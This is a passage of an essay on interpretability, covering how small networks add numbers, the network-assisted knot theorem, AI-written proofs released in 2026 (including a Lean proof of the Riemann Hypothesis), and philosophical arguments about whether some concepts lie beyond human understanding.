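|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The totals give all five circles equal weight, which is only roughly true of the real network. Nanda and colleagues tested their account by removing one step size at a time. The network did worse when they removed any of these five and no worse when they removed any other.

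Later the same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks sometimes add by a second method, which they called the pizza algorithm. The network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their sines and cosines:

$$\frac{(\cos x, \sin x) + (\cos y, \sin y)}{2} = \cos\frac{x-y}{2}\left(\cos\frac{x+y}{2},\ \sin\frac{x+y}{2}\right)$$

The average lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends on $x + y$, so the network only has to work out which slice of the pizza it falls in. If the two numbers are almost opposite each other, the average is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read, so the network relies on its other circles. Small changes in the design led networks to use one method or the other, and some networks mixed them.

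Both methods use familiar concepts in unfamiliar ways. Few people would think of adding whole numbers with trigonometry, but anyone who remembers trigonometry from school can follow either method. The second method also shows the risk of generalizing from one network, because a researcher who understood one and assumed the next worked the same way could have been wrong about which sums would be hard for it.

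This account of a trained network's method is about as complete as any, but the case was unusually favourable. The network was tiny, its task had an exact definition, and mathematicians had studied the relevant trigonometry for centuries.

### From a network's hint to a theorem

Mathematicians can also use a network without understanding it, if it leads them to something they can prove. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind worked with knot theorists András Juhász and Marc Lackenby. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and its signature is a whole number that mathematicians calculate from a surface whose edge is the knot. They can also measure geometric properties of the space around most knots, such as its volume. Nobody knew of a close connection between these properties and the signature.

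The researchers trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, so there had to be some connection. They then measured which inputs affected the prediction most, and three stood out. Juhász and Lackenby combined these three into one new quantity, the slope, and guessed that it was always close to twice the signature, with an error limited by the volume. They found counterexamples to their first version, so they corrected it and proved that for some constant $c$, every knot $K$ of this kind satisfies

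$$\lvert 2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)\rvert \le c \, \frac{\text{vol}(K)}{\text{inj}(K)^{3}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the signature, and $\text{inj}$ is small when the space around the knot has a very narrow part. The proof doesn't use the network, so it holds even if the network was unreliable. Like the retina researchers, the mathematicians used the network for ideas and got their evidence elsewhere.

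The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that ordinary statistics would probably have revealed the same pattern. If he is right, this result shows little about knowledge that only a network could have found. The theorem also explains only part of what the network learned, since it limits the error but doesn't give a rule for the exact signature.

### AI-written proofs in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were writing proofs faster than people could read them. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts about 372 groups of results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew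 three manuscripts within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error invalidated one argument and affected two related papers, and that OpenAI revised 14 others.

By late November about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

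The texts are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI rubbish, although Hector Pasten in Chile thought the ones he looked at gave better credit to other authors. In an article reprinted by Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse?*, a mathematician at Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. The colleague said that as a journal editor he would have thrown the paper away because it was incomprehensible.

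A proof that nobody understands can still be useful. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that one of OpenAI's manuscripts would simplify his research. But he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), which relays a report in the Financial Times. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) identifies the result as a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and says it is still unverified. If Kim uses the result now, his work will depend on a proof he can neither check nor explain.

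A formally checked proof may not match the written proof published with it. In September OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about fluids in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), with a written proof and a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But people who study the written proof may not learn why the checked one works.

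A computer also can't check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved part of another famous problem, on the Yang–Mills theory that physicists use to describe particles. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist, argues that the Lean code proves only a weak kind of existence. The official statement of the problem accepts this kind only if the proof also establishes further properties of the theory, and noticing this requires someone who understands what the problem is for.

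One case is the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how far the number of primes below any given size can stray from a smooth estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the AI model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with no ordinary paper. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities said a day later that they had full confidence in the proof. They had confirmed that the code compiles, that several independent programs accept the proof, and that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined beforehand.

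Very few mathematicians doubt a proof that has passed such checks, but they don't yet understand this one. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said this in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, and added that he still had to do the work. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but it still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

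Alpöge first said that a written version of the proof came to more than 250,000 pages. He later called that figure a joke, gave the real length as about 60,000 pages, and guessed that most of it was unnecessary (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). If he was right, much of the difficulty comes from how the system wrote the proof. Kirchner and colleagues found a similar effect on a small scale: training a model only for correct answers made its solutions to school arithmetic problems unreadable.

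People have already begun to break the proof down. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components. The hardest is an estimate about primes. It depends on long chains of theta lifts, a known technique for turning one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. The hypothesis then follows from the estimate by standard methods.

On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note, written with help from ChatGPT, that proves a version of this last step. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes how it works. Holtz considers a weighted sum over primes and samples it only at fourth powers, such as 1, 16 and 81. If the hypothesis were false, the sum would sometimes become very large, so showing that it stays below a certain limit would prove the hypothesis. Her note doesn't show this, and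 people still have to rely on the Lean code for that part.

Two weeks is too short to judge how much of the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis people will eventually understand. Early signs suggest that it arranges known concepts in an enormous structure. Vedomosti reports that Ana Caraiani, a number theorist at Imperial College London, called it largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people had built. Scott Aaronson expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

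### Where the comparison with networks fails

Teaching can make a hard concept easier. Calculus was once research and is now a school subject, and graduate students learn methods that took their inventors years to develop. Teaching helps much less when the difficulty is length. Nobody will ever read a 200-terabyte proof, so people have to find a better idea, move to a stronger system or leave the details to a computer. A company that wants to understand a large network may therefore face both problems, and more training for its researchers would help only where the concepts are hard.

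People can follow every step of these proofs. This is weaker evidence against ungraspable concepts than it seems, because even a very strange formal proof has to divide into simple steps. If mathematics contains anything ungraspable, it is more likely to be the idea behind a proof than any of its lines. The triples theorem is the closest candidate, but its proof may have no such idea behind it. Until recently, people had also found or at least planned nearly all known proofs, so they mostly saw mathematics that suited human minds. AI-written proofs are a better test, but mathematicians have had only a few months to study them.

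Networks lack several things that make proofs manageable. A proof starts from definitions and a statement that everyone can read. Nobody has an exact definition of a photograph of a dog, let alone of a deceptive answer, so claims about them cannot be stated precisely enough for Lean to check. Mathematicians also divide proofs into lemmas, which are smaller results that a reader can use without reading their proofs. A trained network may not have such clean divisions.

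In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tried to combine mathematical proof with an understanding of how a neural network works. They trained small transformers to find the largest of a few numbers, a task with an exact definition, and proved guarantees about how often the networks were right. Testing every possible input gives the best guarantee, but that proof is very long. Proofs that used the researchers' understanding of the network were much shorter, but gave weaker guarantees. This was partly because the real weights differed from the explanation by many tiny errors with no pattern, and the proof had to allow for all of them adding up in the worst possible way.

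## Whether any concept is beyond every human

Philosophers argued about whether human thought has fixed limits long before there were capable neural networks to study. If it does, some concepts would remain out of reach however good interpretability tools become.

### Limits built into the mind

Rats can learn very complicated mazes for a reward. *Cognitive Capacity* describes the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a maze they can't learn, where the right path turns at the second, third, fifth, seventh and eleventh branches, and so on through the prime numbers. The rule is short, so the rats fail because they can't form the concept of a prime number, not because they have too much to remember. Chomsky concludes that humans, who are also mammals, presumably have limits of the same sort.

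Chomsky's main argument is that whatever makes learning possible also limits it. He thinks children can learn a language from patchy evidence because they are born expecting certain kinds of grammar, which would prevent them from learning other kinds this way. He supposes that people also have an innate "science-forming faculty", which puts some theories within their reach and others outside it. He calls a question a "problem" if people could answer it and a "mystery" if they never could. The mechanism of heredity was a problem even before the discovery of DNA. He doesn't think anyone can draw a sharp line between the two.

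In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued more generally that any theory of the mind must attribute some structure to it, because things without structure, such as bricks, don't learn. He thought that structure must restrict which beliefs a mind can have, so every mind is "epistemically bounded", meaning that there are truths it can't think. If he is right, neural networks are bounded too, though perhaps with different limits from people.

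Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, accepts that minds have constraints but denies that these must put some truths out of reach. He imagines one creature that locates a point by two coordinates, and another that divides space into frames, and each frame into smaller ones. Each may be unable to use the other's method, but both can pick out the same point. So a mind can be limited in how it represents things without being limited in what it can represent.

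This is a good reply to Fodor, but it is less reassuring about interpretability, because one method can need a much longer description than another to reach the same precision. With coordinates, a diagonal line is $x = y$. If the second creature halves each side of its frame ten times, it has to list 1,024 small squares to approximate the same line. Similarly, a concept could be simple for a network but take an enormously long description in human terms.

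The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't produce a grasp of it. A monkey is closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn argues that people are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness:

1. People can't find the property by introspection, which shows them their experiences but not how those depend on the brain.
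2. They can't find it by looking at the brain, because the senses show only things arranged in space, and no spatial arrangement seems to explain an experience.
3. They can't infer it either. Scientists introduce unseen things, such as molecules, to explain what they observe, and nothing they observe in a brain requires this property.

McGinn thinks greater intelligence wouldn't help a mind that still formed its concepts from perception and introspection. Fodor sums this up in *Too hard for our kind of mind* (London Review of Books) as the possibility that people are "smart in the wrong way".

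The third step is the weakest, because it assumes that people can't form concepts very different from what they observe. Even if that assumption is right about consciousness, it gives little reason to expect ungraspable concepts in a chess program. Researchers can observe the positions that activate a feature, measure the activity, and change it to see how the moves change. They don't have to connect an inner experience with a physical object, as they would to explain consciousness.

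### Whether people are like rats

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, objects that a monkey isn't baffled by electrons, because it can't understand the question. He asks for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand the answer. McGinn suggests that children are often in this position, but they usually grow out of it.

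Dennett also thinks it is misleading to judge people by their brains alone, which probably couldn't do long division without pencil and paper. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) compare other animals to adding machines and people to computers. An adding machine does one kind of task, but a computer, which descends from such machines, can run any program. Language, writing and mathematics may have made a similar difference to human thought. Boudry and colleagues also imagine alien scientists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and decided that humans could never understand curved space, because nothing in their evolution had prepared them for it. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since.

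These arguments seriously weaken the inference from rats to people. But they rely on a one-sided record, since people can list the difficult concepts they have learned but not the ones they have missed, just as a list of the mazes a rat has solved would leave out the ones it can't.

Dennett adds that Chomsky and Fodor both say people can understand infinitely many sentences, and he asks why these wouldn't include the ones that explain consciousness. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, does call ordinary language use "innovative without bounds". But an infinite set can still leave a lot out, as the even numbers leave out all the odd ones. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, considers human language "horribly limited", and human thought along with it. If he is right, language may have greatly expanded what people can understand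 without enabling them to understand everything.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. Part of his case is that general-purpose computers can simulate one another, so a person with enough paper could carry out every step of an alien or artificial mind that works by computation. People can make up for differences in speed and memory with technology.

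But a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Some of Searle's critics replied that the man, the rules and the paper together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the man himself doesn't understand it, and interpretability requires the person to understand. A researcher who worked through AlphaZero's calculations by hand could produce its moves without seeing why they were good.

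Deutsch thinks people understand things by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses, not just by following steps, so the researcher could study the calculations and look for an explanation. But the universality of computers doesn't guarantee that the researcher would find one. A laptop can run any chess program without being able to write one. We have very good reasons to think that computation is universal in Deutsch's sense, but it is a further conjecture that human explanation is universal too, and the strong form of explanatory optimism depends on something like that conjecture.

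### Davidson on untranslatable concepts

In his 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a set of concepts wholly untranslatable into ours makes no sense. To treat someone's noises as a language, we have to work out what the speaker believes and means, and we can do this only by assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true by our own standards. For instance, we assume that someone who shouts during a storm is probably talking about the weather. If we could translate nothing, we would have no grounds for calling the noises a language.

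A machine's success might provide such grounds. If a program beats every champion at Go, its activity evidently tracks something about the game, even if nobody can translate any of that activity. Davidson could answer that people who say the program is trying to win have already begun to translate what it does.

The claim that some concepts are beyond every human doesn't require total failure. Davidson treated partial failure separately. He thought that differences make sense only against a background of agreement, and that in such cases no sharp line separates a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. His view still allows a chess network to share nearly all its concepts with people but have one they can't learn. For language models, total failure is especially unlikely. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers the idea that any system that learns a human language acquires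 the concepts that language expresses.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson by imagining that nobody's mind developed beyond the age of nine. Nobody could then understand general relativity, but it would still be true, and a philosopher who claimed that nothing lay beyond human concepts would be mistaken. The example shows that there could be truths people can't grasp, but not that adults actually face any.

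### Picturing a theory and using it

Much of this dispute depends on what people mean by "understand". Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish having a true theory from grasping it intuitively. People can have either without the other. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy is easy enough to grasp but false. Quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions, yet physicists struggle to imagine how a particle can be in two places at once. Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn shows at most that people would never find the true theory of consciousness intuitive, not that they couldn't discover it.

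A tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, shows how people can work with something they can't picture. Each corner of a cube corresponds to a list of three digits, each 0 or 1, and two corners share an edge if their lists differ in exactly one digit. A tesseract needs four digits, so it has $2^4 = 16$ corners. Each corner has four edges, and each edge joins two corners, so there are $16 \times 4 / 2 = 32$ edges. A schoolchild can follow this count, though probably no mathematician can picture a tesseract as clearly as a cube.

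Boudry and colleagues argue that intuition can also improve. Students of quantum mechanics have to trust the calculations at first, but experts often know roughly what the answer should be before they calculate it. If there is a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect people to reach it gradually, as each advance takes more effort. They accept that people may never fully comprehend some theories, but they want anyone who declares a question unanswerable to show that no combination of tools, including future ones, would help. Nobody could show that, and an optimist can't show that some combination of tools will always work.

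Tools also make it harder to say who understands what. In an example Vlerick discusses, a colour-blind man learns which objects are red by asking his wife. He can then sort them correctly, though he has never seen red. Similarly, a chemist can identify acids with litmus paper without sensing acidity. But a rat could run the prime-number maze if someone put a lamp at every prime branch and taught it to turn at the lamps, and it would know no more about primes than before. The chemist understands acidity better than the rat understands primes because she also has a theory of why the paper changes colour.

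A group can also understand something that none of its members fully understands. According to Boudry and colleagues, probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. As with the Linux kernel, such shared understanding depends on dividing the subject into parts that people can understand separately.

### Calculations too long to check

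The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a related problem about computer simulations in 2009. He called a process essentially epistemically opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know everything relevant to knowledge of the process. A simulation may take billions of steps, more than anyone can inspect. Nobody can inspect all the calculations in a large language model either.

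Julian Newman replied in 2016 that software isn't inherently opaque, because programmers who divide a program into well-designed parts can understand it without following every step. That is a reasonable answer for a climate model, but nobody designs the parts of an ordinary neural network. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek accepted that simulations are opaque but argued that people can trust a method they don't understand if there is good evidence that it is reliable.

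How serious the problem is also depends on which steps are relevant. Someone who knows Wolfram's rule 30 doesn't need to inspect each of a million steps. A calculation can also be far too long for a person to check even if people can grasp every concept in it, as with the 200-terabyte proof.

### A rule with 250 quantities

Consider an invented rule about 250 yes-or-no quantities. Write each quantity $x_i$ as $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no. These make 31,125 pairs, and someone has tossed a coin to give each pair a weight $w_{ij}$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The rule's answer is yes if this score is positive:

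$$s = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, x_i x_j$$

Each pair counts toward one answer or the other, depending on its weight and on whether its two quantities agree. The table of weights almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because it came from coin tosses. But a simple learning method that adjusts one weight for each pair could learn the rule from perhaps a few hundred thousand examples, well enough to get most new cases right. So a system can learn a rule that works on new cases even when the rule has no short description. The regularity it has found is that only pairs matter, but it still has to learn 31,125 weights.

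No single quantity says anything about the answer, because reversing all 250 leaves the score unchanged. Knowing some of the pairs helps only slowly. If all combinations of the quantities are equally likely, somebody who adds up only part of the score will do about this well:

| Share of the pairs used | Right answers |
|---|---|
| A single pair | 50.2% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% |
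| 99% | 97% |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a remark that people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". For this rule, each increase in precision requires learning thousands more weights.

Nobody could picture all these pairs at once. If grasping a concept means picturing it, nobody can grasp this rule. But by that standard, people already use many concepts they can't grasp, such as the tesseract.

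People can grasp the rule if grasping means being able to predict the answers. Someone with the table and a pencil could work through one case in about nine hours, at one pair per second. They might even be able to memorise the table, since Rajveer Meena recited 70,000 digits of pi from memory in 2015, more than twice as many symbols as the table contains. But someone who had memorised the table could still be unable to say anything useful about a new case without doing the whole sum.

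Third, grasping could mean being able to explain the rule to others. A teacher could explain how the score works in a few minutes and then hand over the table. But if a student asked why the answer in one case was yes, the teacher could only reply that 15,650 pairs counted toward yes and 15,475 toward no. There is no deeper reason, because the weights came from coin tosses. If an explanation has to make the answer unsurprising, neither a human nor a more intelligent being could give one.

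A group wouldn't necessarily do better. If 125 people took 249 pairs each, they could add up their totals and have the answer in about five minutes. But they would be acting as a calculator, since each member could report only a number, whereas the physicists who found the Higgs boson could each explain what their part contributed.

| What grasping requires | Can people grasp this rule? | Must ungraspable concepts exist? |
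|---|---|---|
| Picturing the whole concept at once | No | Yes, including some that people already use |
| Predicting, with unlimited time and tools | Yes | No, if a computer can calculate the concept |
| Predicting from a description short enough to learn | Only if 31,125 weights count as short | Yes |
| Explaining to others why its answers make sense | The method, but not the weights | Nobody has shown that they must |

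Some concepts have no description short enough for a person to read, which follows from the same kind of counting that Yampolskiy used. With 32 yes-or-no facts there are about 4.3 billion possible cases, and most rules for answering them are no shorter than the full list of answers, which nobody could read in a lifetime. But a network couldn't learn one of these rules well from a small sample of cases, because the answers in the sample would give it no information about the others. The argument therefore doesn't show that any useful network contains such a concept.

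The 250-quantity rule is more troubling because a network could learn it. It's hard to say how common such rules are in the world. In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues linked 12,111 variations in human DNA to height. Their statistical model adds up the effects of these variations, so it's simpler than a rule in which every pair interacts. Biologists know that many of the variations lie near genes involved in growth, and they can explain why tall parents tend to have tall children. But they still use a computer to predict a particular child's height from all 12,111 variations.
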